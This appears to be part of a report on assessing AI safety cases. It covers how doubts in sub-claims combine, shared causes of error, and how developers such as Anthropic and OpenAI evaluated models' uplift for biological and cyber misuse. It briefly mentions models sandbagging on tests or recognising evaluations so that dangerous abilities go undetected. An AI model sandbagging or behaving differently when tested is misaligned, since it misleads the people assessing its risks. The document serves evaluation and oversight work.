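Suppose the assessor started at 30%, and a harmless model would pass 90% of the time. A harmless model is then 18 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so a pass reduces the doubt from 30% to 2.3%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use the logarithm of this ratio to check how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. (Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and assessing safety arguments.)

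The overall doubt grows with the number of sub-claims, even if every test has the same 5% error rate. Suppose there are 24 actor–step pairs, and testing lowers the chance that each pair's sub-claim is false from 30% to 2.3%. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false is then 43%, assuming the errors are independent.

### The rules for combining doubts

The overall doubt can't be smaller than the largest single doubt, because one false sub-claim is enough to make the whole claim false. It also can't be larger than the sum of the doubts, because the sum counts every way of being wrong at least once. Between these limits, it depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, the chance that every sub-claim is true is the product of the separate chances, so

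*D* = 1 − (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *d*<sub>*n*</sub>)

where each *d* is the doubt in one sub-claim.

| Sub-claims | Overall doubt if they always fail together | If errors are independent | Upper limit (the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 at 3% each | 3% | 16.7% | 18% |
| 24 at 2% each | 2% | 38% | 48% |
| 50 at 2% each | 2% | 64% | 100% |

The sum of the doubts is exact only if no two sub-claims can be false at once. If the doubts are independent, the sum is slightly too high for six sub-claims and far too high for fifty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly states that the sum is exact for independent doubts.

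With fifty sub-claims, an assessor can be 98% sure of each one and still think the whole claim is probably false. The fifty doubts of 2% add up to 100%, so the sum puts no useful limit on the doubt in the whole claim. A developer that adds a real attacker to its table also adds doubt, so this method penalises thorough work. Barrett and colleagues note that more thorough arguments tend to come out with lower confidence for this reason.

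To keep the total doubt across fifty sub-claims below 5%, the developer has to reduce the doubt about each one to below 0.1%. A pass on the test described above would achieve that only if the assessor had less than 1.8% doubt about each sub-claim before testing.

Doubts combine differently for a remaining-barrier claim, which is false for an actor only if the model supplies every step he lacks. Suppose he lacks three steps, and the assessor is 90% confident for each one that the model does not supply it. If the assessor's errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that the model supplies at least one step but only a 0.1% chance that it supplies all three. If the errors always occur together, both chances are 10%. Extra barriers can therefore greatly reduce the doubt in a remaining-barrier claim, but only if the evidence for them is independent.

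### Shared causes of error

Errors in a developer's sub-claims are rarely independent. The same team usually writes the tests, uses the same methods to elicit the model's abilities and grades the results with the same software. If those methods are weak, the measured uplift may be too low at every step. Many sub-claims could also be wrong at once if the model sandbags, or if commercial pressure leads the team to choose tasks the model does badly.

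Suppose a developer runs two tests of the same sub-claim, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If the errors are independent, both tests wrongly pass it 1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that a flaw in their shared test suite makes both tests wrongly pass the model, the combined chance rises to 5% + 95% × 1%, or about 6%. A third test built on the same suite would reduce it only to about 5%.

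When sub-claims about different steps share a cause of error, the overall doubt falls, but an error does more harm. Suppose six sub-claims with 3% doubt each cover the six steps of one pathway, and the model doubles the actor's chance at each step where the sub-claim is false. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one sub-claim is false is 16.7%, but usually only one is, and the actor's overall chance of success doubles. If all six always fail together, the chance of error is only 3%, but an error makes the actor 64 times as likely to succeed. The expected increase in the actor's chance of success is about 19% if the errors are independent and 189% if the sub-claims fail together.

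The developer can handle a shared cause of doubt by giving it its own row in the table. If six sub-claims each have 3% doubt, with 2 percentage points from weak elicitation and 1 from causes specific to the step, the overall doubt is at most 2% + 6 × 1%, or 8%, instead of 18%. For fifty sub-claims at 2% each, of which 1.5 points are shared, the limit falls from 100% to 26.5%. The developer can then reduce the shared part for every sub-claim at once, for example by having a second team elicit the model's abilities with its own methods.

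Some shared flaws are easy to detect. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the test software is broken and records every run as a failure. The developer adds an easy, harmless task that the model should complete 95% of the time. If the software records a failure, the chance that it is broken rises to 51%, which weakens the evidence of inability from all the other tests. A recorded success rules out this flaw but not weak elicitation, which might affect only hard tasks.

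For more complicated dependencies, an assessor can draw a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each uncertain fact to the facts it depends on, with a probability for every combination. Littlewood and Wright built one for an argument that uses evidence from both testing and formal verification (a mathematical check of software against its specification). In an example that Bloomfield and Rushby adapted from them, engineers use one specification both to write the software and to judge its test results. An error in the specification can make the software wrong and also lead the tests to accept it. The tests become much better at rejecting bad software when engineers first check that the specification is testable.

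Bloomfield and Rushby invented the probabilities in that example, and they argue that the relationships matter more than the exact values. An AI developer faces a similar problem if it uses one threat model to choose both the tasks and the pass marks. An automated test and a human trial based on that threat model could then be wrong for the same reason.

Experts' estimates of doubt can share errors too. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts with different roles and estimate how likely each defeater in the cyber template was to hold. The average was between 62% and 73% for seven of the eight defeaters, and ten repetitions gave similar answers. The panel's probabilities had been better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus on 100 general forecasting questions, which is some evidence for the method. The similar answers across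 repetitions show that the procedure is consistent, but the copies share one model's training and blind spots, so their answers could all be wrong in the same way.

### Doubt about the lists

The developer also has to add its doubt about whether it has listed every plausible actor and pathway. More testing of the listed steps doesn't reduce this doubt. If the doubt about the listed sub-claims is 10% and the chance of a dangerous omission is another 10%, the overall doubt is at most 20%. Halving the doubt about the sub-claims lowers that maximum to 15%, and even perfect tests of the listed steps would leave the 10% from possible omissions.

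Goemans and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. Their cyber template assumes some claims of completeness without evidence, including the claim that it has identified every important reason why a test might underestimate the model. The template divides attacks into known and new types, which covers every attack by definition but leaves all the doubt about unlisted attacks in the branch for new types. Barrett and colleagues found this branch very hard to assess. If monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, the assessor has to estimate the harm from an attack that nobody can yet describe.

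A developer can roughly estimate how many pathways are missing by having two teams list pathways separately. Suppose one team lists 20 pathways and the other lists 15, of which 12 are also on the first list. The second team found 60% of the first team's pathways. If it also found 60% of all pathways, there are about 25 in total. Together the teams have listed 23, so about two are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, using the share of marked fish they catch again.

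If the assessor estimates that two pathways are missing, and thinks each has a 5% chance of making the overall claim false, together they add up to 10% doubt. But the estimate of missing pathways assumes that the two teams listing them work independently. If both teams work from the same published incidents, their lists will overlap more than they should, and the estimate will be too low. It would help to choose teams with different backgrounds, such as police investigators and laboratory scientists, and to keep them apart until both have finished.

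### Confidence numbers and their critics

The cyber template treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future work assign a probability to each claim and carry these probabilities up through the argument. Barrett and colleagues tried this on an expanded fragment of the template, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

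Multiplying illustrative probabilities of between 60% and 90% for the fragment's seven components gave 17% confidence in its claim, and adding up the doubts about each component gave 0%. Under either rule, 95% confidence in the fragment would require about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues expect that level to be extremely difficult to reach, and the fragment is only a small part of the whole argument.

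Both rules came from Assurance 2.0. The 2020 paper *Assurance 2.0* included an early form of adding up doubts. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby assess confidence from four perspectives: the logic of the argument, its probabilities, the answers to objections and the risks that remain. They apply numbers only after judging the argument logically sound.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both produce very low confidence in an argument's top claim and take little account of the argument's structure. They now choose a rule based on how the sub-claims are related.

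| Relation between the sub-claims | Rule | Example from the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Independent lines of evidence for one claim | Multiply the doubts | 5% × 10% = 0.5% doubt |
| Separate parts of a problem | Average the confidence, weighted by each part's share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% confidence |
| Each depends on the one before | Multiply each confidence, given that the earlier sub-claims are true | 48% × 81% × 56% = 22% confidence |

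The first rule suits two tests of the same actor–step pair if they share no flaw. In the 2025 report's example, the assessor is only 90% confident that the two lines of evidence are adequately independent. That doubt lowers confidence in the claim from 99.5% to 89.5%, slightly below the 90% that the weaker line provided alone.

A developer shouldn't use the second rule for a missing-step claim, because the weighted average is not the chance that every sub-claim is true. If the errors are independent, that chance is 68% in the table's example, and with fifty sub-claims at 2% doubt each, it is 36% even though the average confidence is 98%. The sum and the product can give discouraging answers, but they concern the right question, which is whether any sub-claim is false.

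Graydon and Holloway object to confidence numbers more generally. They examined twelve methods of calculating them, made small changes to the published examples and often got implausible results. In one example, engineers argue that a system is safe because they have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In a missing-step argument, leaving out almost every attacker would likewise barely lower the calculated confidence.

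Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this result by multiplying by confidence in the list, which reduces the answer to almost zero. In another counterexample, nineteen sub-claims are strong and one is very weak, so the average hides the weak one. They reply that an assessor using Assurance 2.0 would have rejected the weak sub-claim before calculating anything. This is a good answer for one obviously weak sub-claim, but not for fifty that each seem 98% likely to be true.

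In a third counterexample, which is harder to dismiss, two sub-claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger one into ten parts and gives each 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and confidence in each part would change with the division. But the developer of a missing-step argument chooses how to divide the pathway, and could raise the average by splitting the steps where the model is clearly useless.

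Graydon and Holloway also found that supporters of these methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway want more validation before anyone uses the numbers to approve a critical system. Many practitioners seem to agree. In Barrett and colleagues' interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), only 1 of 19 people had a positive opinion of quantitative methods and 13 had a negative one.

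The same study describes a simpler alternative, reporting how many defeaters the developer has resolved, such as "20 out of 24". This avoids false precision, but it doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and the four that remain may be the most serious. Both words and numbers can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently, and the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numbers that understated the uncertainty.

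The criticism is a good reason not to treat 4.9% doubt as a pass and 5.1% as a failure. It is a weaker reason to avoid calculating, because even rough figures can show which sub-claims contribute most of the doubt. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values and use them mainly for comparisons. Even without precise inputs, the combination rules show that an argument with fifty necessary sub-claims needs far stronger evidence for each one than an argument with six.

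### Making a long table usable

A developer with too much overall doubt can focus its tests on the decisive pairs, merge pairs, weight the pairs by consequence, or report a range. Only the first two can reduce the doubt itself.

Concentrating tests works well when a few pairs contribute most of the doubt. Suppose ten pairs have 6% doubt each and forty have 1% each, so the sum is 100%. Reducing the ten to 1% each lowers the sum to 50%. Halving the doubt in the other forty instead lowers the sum only to 80% and takes four times as many tests. But even 50% is far too high. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that ten minor concerns might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

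Barrett and colleagues propose a score for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. They add the probability that the defeater holds to the confidence the developer would gain by refuting it, then divide the sum by the effort required. In their example, a defeater about undetected attacks scores 1.38 and one about managers ignoring the shutdown procedure scores 0.85. Adding the two quantities is a mistake because a very likely defeater would score highly even if it made no difference to the conclusion. Multiplying them would avoid this, and the first defeater would then score about four times as high as the second, instead of 1.6 times.

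Merging pairs reduces doubt only if the same evidence covers both. For example, two actors may lack the same step and have similar tools, so one test that meets the stricter of their two tolerances can support both sub-claims. Errors in the two sub-claims then have mostly the same cause, and the combined doubt is close to the larger of the two doubts instead of their sum. Without such evidence, if each pair has 2% doubt, the merged pair can still have up to 4%, so an assessor who writes 2% understates the possible doubt.

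When sub-claims are weighted by consequence, their expected harms can be added whether or not the errors are independent, as long as the harm from one false sub-claim doesn't depend on whether others are also false. Suppose fifty sub-claims have 2% doubt each. If false, 49 of them would each add $1 million a year in damage, and one would add $1 billion. The expected damage is about $21 million a year, of which $20 million comes from the billion-dollar sub-claim. Reducing the doubt in that sub-claim to 0.2% lowers the total to about $3 million.

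The chance that some sub-claim is false is still 63%, so the developer can't assert the missing-step claim. It can claim only that the expected added harm is below a stated limit. If several steps belong to one pathway, it also has to calculate what happens if the model helps with more than one, because the uplifts multiply. It should report the chance of the worst outcome separately, since an expected harm of $3 million doesn't show that a $1 billion loss is possible.

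Reporting a range makes the remaining uncertainty visible. If six sub-claims each have a 3% chance of being wrong, an assessor who doesn't know how the errors are related should report 3% to 18% and base the decision on the upper figure. Murray and colleagues sample from a range for every estimate in their risk models, and argue that this lets them make high-level claims with high confidence despite uncertain inputs.

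This approach can produce too narrow a range if the simulation ignores shared errors. Suppose each of fifty doubts could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. If the simulation draws each doubt separately, the high and low values mostly cancel out, and the overall doubt is nearly always close to 64%. But if the same optimistic assessor set all fifty, they could all be too low. The overall doubt could then be anywhere from 40% to 78%, even if whether one sub-claim is wrong is independent of whether the others are.

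Barrett and colleagues recommend that assessors tell executives the chance that something will go wrong instead of the chance that it won't, because positive wording can encourage people to take more risk. The report should therefore tell executives that there is "up to an 18% chance that this claim is false", not that there is "at least 82% confidence" in it. It should also list the sub-claims that contribute most to the 18%, and the harm that would follow if each were false.

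## What to do when a step cannot be ruled out

When a trial doesn't support a sub-claim, the developer should first work out whether the sub-claim is false or only unproven. In the five-step example, the tolerance for the skilled individual at step three is 8 points of uplift. Suppose a trial has 250 people in each group, and 10% of those without the model complete the step. If 25% of those with the model complete it, the 95% lower bound on the uplift is about 9.5 points, so the sub-claim is false. If 16% complete it, the uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 11 points, so the sub-claim is unproven.

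In either case, the developer can't yet assert the missing-step claim. It has five options, and each one needs new evidence.

| Option | What the developer now has to prove |
|---|---|
| Test further | A new trial, planned in advance and reported alongside the first, puts the uplift within tolerance. |
| Limit the claim to fewer actors | The actors left out are implausible, or another argument covers them. |
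| Fall back on the remaining-barrier claim | Every actor still lacks a step that he can't obtain elsewhere or avoid, for as long as people use the model. |
| Rely on safeguards | The safeguards keep the help from the actor, however he tries to get round them. |
| Restrict release | No plausible attacker can get access, including by theft. |

### Testing again or leaving actors out

Further testing can support an unproven sub-claim only if it is true, and works best when the true uplift is far below the tolerance. If the true uplift were 6 points, a trial would need about 4,800 people in each group to have a 90% chance of showing that it was below 8 points. Few developers could afford that. More tests also help less if the model can recognise them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous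 ability could go undetected.

Leaving some actors out of the claim takes less work but is easier to abuse. In the five-step example, the model is within tolerance only for organised groups. Using the invented numbers of attempts, it adds about 1.7 successful attacks a year by novices, 0.4 by skilled individuals and 0.03 by groups. A developer could truthfully claim that the model gives organised groups little help, but the claim would leave out more than 98% of the added attacks.

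A developer is justified in narrowing its claim to exclude an actor if the reason doesn't depend on the bad result. A reviewer can check this by applying the new rule to earlier models. If the developer would also have excluded the actor when its previous model passed, the reason is probably genuine. The reviewer should see the results under both the old and new rules. The safety case should also cover the excluded actor elsewhere, through safeguards or restrictions, because narrowing the claim doesn't address the risk he poses.

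Anthropic, for example, narrowed its claim about Claude Sonnet 5 by actor. It considered the model's uplift limited for people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people with existing expertise. Anthropic was candid about who is left out, but a team of experts who lack one step also can't develop the weapon without help, so it isn't clear which group they belong to.

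### Safeguards, restrictions and barriers

If the developer relies on safeguards instead of arguing that the model is unable to help, the measured uplift still determines how effective those safeguards must be. In the five-step example, the model's uplift for the skilled individual is 30 points and the tolerance is 8, so the safeguards must prevent at least 73% of such attackers from getting the model's help. For novices, the uplift is 35 points and the tolerance is 2, so the safeguards must stop at least 94%.

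These are percentages of attackers who never get the help, which is much harder to achieve than blocking the same percentage of requests. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and its errors are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

The developer also needs a different kind of test, in which skilled people attack the safeguards, because its tests for inability are run with the safeguards off.

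Restricting release means fewer people can use the model, but the developer then has to argue that its vetting and security are adequate. An attacker might steal a password, bribe an employee of a trusted partner or steal the weights.

The part of a task that trial participants leave unfinished is a barrier only if a real attacker would also fail at it with all his time, money and colleagues. A trial that refutes the missing-step claim often seems to support the remaining-barrier claim, because participants get a lot of help from the model but still don't finish. Experts who leave a gap in a plan after 16 hours might close it with another week of work.

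### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

A developer that can't show a model is below a threshold can treat it as though it were above. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an early case. The company ran trials of acquiring a biological weapon, expert red-teaming and virology tasks, among other tests, but could not rule out uplift at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. It therefore released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

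OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, treating it as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution. That threshold concerns a novice trying to create a known threat. In February 2026 it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber as a precaution, though the cyber threshold doesn't specify an actor. A precautionary rating means only that OpenAI was no longer relying on the model being unable to supply a missing step, not that it had identified a step the model could supply. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

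This approach keeps the burden of proof on the developer, but many of its drawbacks fall on legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it conceded that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests.

Another drawback is that the developer may stop investigating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that if safeguards already keep the risk low, the company may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is understandable, but without an estimate of the uplift, nobody can tell how strong the safeguards need to be.

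### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) considers a more capable attacker. The CBRN-4 threshold was substantial uplift to a moderately resourced state programme, such as by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it.

Anthropic separates tests that can rule an ability out from tests that can rule it in. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the ability. If the model does well, it may or may not have the ability. Most of the automated tests for CBRN-4 could no longer rule abilities out. For example, Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to exceed the rule-out mark on all six short computational biology tasks. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on two human trials and on red-teaming by more than a dozen experts.

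In the first trial, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to plan new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. But Anthropic had registered in advance that it would need to see both a significant difference and at least some participants fully succeeding. The graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was likely to succeed. Requiring full success makes the trial a test of the whole task. For a claim that the model can't supply a missing step, the doubled score would matter more.

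In the second trial, PhD-level experts wrote a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic ran the trial with three models but gave participants a different amount of time in each round.

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

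Failures fall steadily as time increases, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the difference comes from the models. A state programme would also have far longer than four days.

Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important sign of increasing ability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered this threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and consultation with experts. Anthropic said the new threshold better represents the difficulties people meet when they carry out a complex protocol in the physical world. Opus 4.5 had come within 1.1 failures of the old threshold, while Opus 4.6 was 4.8 above the new one. Opus 4.6 was above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect the outcome, and Anthropic disclosed both.

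That reason is plausible if a single critical failure ruins the work. But a state programme employs specialists who could find and correct some failures. It matters whether they could also correct the rest, and a count of failures can't show this. A reviewer should ask which failures remained, and whether Anthropic changed the mark before or after it saw the results.

Anthropic qualified its conclusion by warning that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out the next threshold, and that it had a limited understanding of the attackers, partly because it couldn't get restricted information. Zhang reads this as an admission that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out such help to attackers, although Anthropic formally judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but thought Anthropic's process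 was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. The changing time limits and marks support that criticism.

A developer could also prepare for misuse by writing the argument from safeguards before the inability argument fails. Anthropic took a similar approach to the threshold for automating AI research. It committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for each more capable model, so that it wouldn't have to rely on difficult and subjective judgements of ability. That report covers harmful actions by the model itself and leaves out misuse.

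Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on the Cybench benchmark, and Anthropic concluded that its existing tests could no longer track progress. It promised harder tests and more monitoring. OpenAI, which did have a threshold, treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having crossed it that same month.

### Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

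The first threshold, CB-1, covers models that can give significant help with known weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 56% on a set of virology questions on which experts had averaged 22%. On a test of evading the screening that DNA suppliers use, it fell short of even the lower level of concern. Anthropic said it would treat the model as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, so these mixed results were enough for it to apply that classification.

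The second threshold, CB-2, concerns a well-resourced team that lacks one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might cross it came from a harmless exercise about protecting crops from disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours, using the model. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

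Six teams are too few to show that generalists did better. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time. Equal performance would still be worrying, because it would mean the model had made up for the missing specialist. No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would otherwise have been.

Anthropic found that the model rarely produced new ideas, had poor strategic judgement, and sometimes carried out plans containing flaws it had already identified. In another trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

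Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also concluded that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers and might now replace world-class experts in a few areas.

These conclusions are consistent only because CB-2 concerns a weapon's entire development. If a team lacks a specialist in one of those few areas, the model may supply its missing step. A claim that the model cannot supply the steps a well-resourced team is missing would therefore fail on this evidence. Anthropic acted much as though such a claim had failed. It added classifiers (automatic filters) that restrict Fable 5's use for frontier biology research and pass those requests to an older Opus model, and it began a programme to give vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. The argument for Fable 5 therefore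 also depends on the older model and its safeguards being acceptable.

A reviewer should ask whether the May revision of the threshold affected the result. The February version counted a substantial acceleration of a state programme's existing work. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably accelerate expert teams and materially increase their chances of success, so it would have been hard to justify placing the model below the earlier threshold. The revision may have been a good one, but Anthropic should explain how it would have assessed Mythos 5 under the old wording and what further protection the model would then have needed.

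Some of the evidence that the model can't supply a step is also weak when the attacker is a well-resourced team. Anthropic gave less weight to impressive test results partly because getting the best out of a model takes both scientific and AI expertise, but such a team could hire people with both. Anthropic also expects that better prompting and software could fix some of the weaknesses its testers saw, such as invented citations.

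The safeguards also leave a gap, because filters on Fable 5 don't restrict someone who has stolen the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the unsafeguarded biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. For such states, the argument rests largely on Anthropic's view that they aren't currently prioritising these attempts, and their priorities could change without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic judged the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model and significantly uncertain.

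Anthropic reached the same two verdicts for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, treating CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not.

### When a valid argument expires

An argument that is sound when a model is released can be false a year later. The most obvious cause is a new model, but the argument can also become false for the old model, even if that model is unchanged.

Better elicitation raises the uplift people can get. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators watch public leaderboards and developer forums for new methods, although some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret.

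When computing gets cheaper, an attacker can afford more attempts. At $168 per run, the attacker with $1,000 can afford five runs. If each run succeeds 2% of the time, he has about a 10% chance of completing the step. If the price falls to $42, he can afford 23 runs, and his chance rises to 37% at the same success rate. A developer that based its sub-claim on five attempts would then have to withdraw it.

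The baseline can also change, which lowers the tolerance at other steps. The effect on measured uplift depends on how the developer defines uplift. In February, Anthropic measured help to people with basic technical backgrounds against the tools available in 2023. At the launch of Fable 5, it described uplift as help that attackers couldn't have received from other sources. If those sources include more recent AI models, the second definition could make a model look safer as its competitors improve. A developer should keep the old baseline alongside any new one, so that a reviewer can see whether the model or the baseline has changed.

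It would help to attach a trigger to each assumption when writing the safety case. For example, the developer could promise to retest a step if the cost of a run halves, or if a competitor's model scores above a stated threshold on a step the argument treats as a barrier.

Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, and uses the card for each major release to explain how the new model changes the latest report. Its policy requires a new analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Because this requirement depends only on Anthropic's own models, a competitor's release or a fall in prices wouldn't trigger a new analysis, and the next Risk Report would have to cover them.

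### Revision, emergencies and open weights

For new types of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring and two protocols. The developer monitors how people use the model and what attackers are doing more generally, with help from governments, outside specialists and networks that share threat information.

The revision protocol is a written policy, attached to the safety case, for how the developer will update the safety case when circumstances change. The emergency protocol sets out how the developer will quickly take the model offline if there is evidence that the safety case is failing.

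A missing-step argument needs these procedures for known attacks as well, because a familiar attack can become possible for a new actor when the baseline changes. The revision protocol should specify which sub-claims to recheck after each trigger, who decides, and how long the decision may take. The emergency protocol should include measures less drastic than a shutdown, such as blocking one subject or suspending some accounts, since a company will be more willing to use them. Even a shutdown can't take back a plan or software that an attacker already has.

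None of these measures works well once the weights are public. Zhang points out that a developer hosting its own model can update filters, withdraw access, watch for misuse or shut the system down. After an open-weight release, attackers can privately remove the safeguards and train the model further for a harmful purpose. The developer can revise the safety case, but that won't change what people can do with the copies.

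An open-weight developer therefore has to set its limit for the whole time that people are likely to use the model. Suppose that each year, better elicitation multiplies the uplift by 1.3 and outside help multiplies the actor's chance at the other steps by 1.25. To stay within today's tolerance of 8 points, adjusted for that outside help, a hosted model that the developer will retest in a year must have a measured uplift below about 5 points, and an open model that people will use for three years must have one below 2.

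Every attacker also keeps access to open models that have already been released. Zhang describes how OpenAI assessed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks. Zhang also cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If that is right, restricting a closed model may delay an attacker's access to a missing step by only about that long.

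A developer that is unsure about a step could first offer the model only through its own servers and learn how people get the best results from it. It could then repeat the tests with the best of those methods, and publish the weights only if the uplift is below the stricter limit for the model's expected lifetime.
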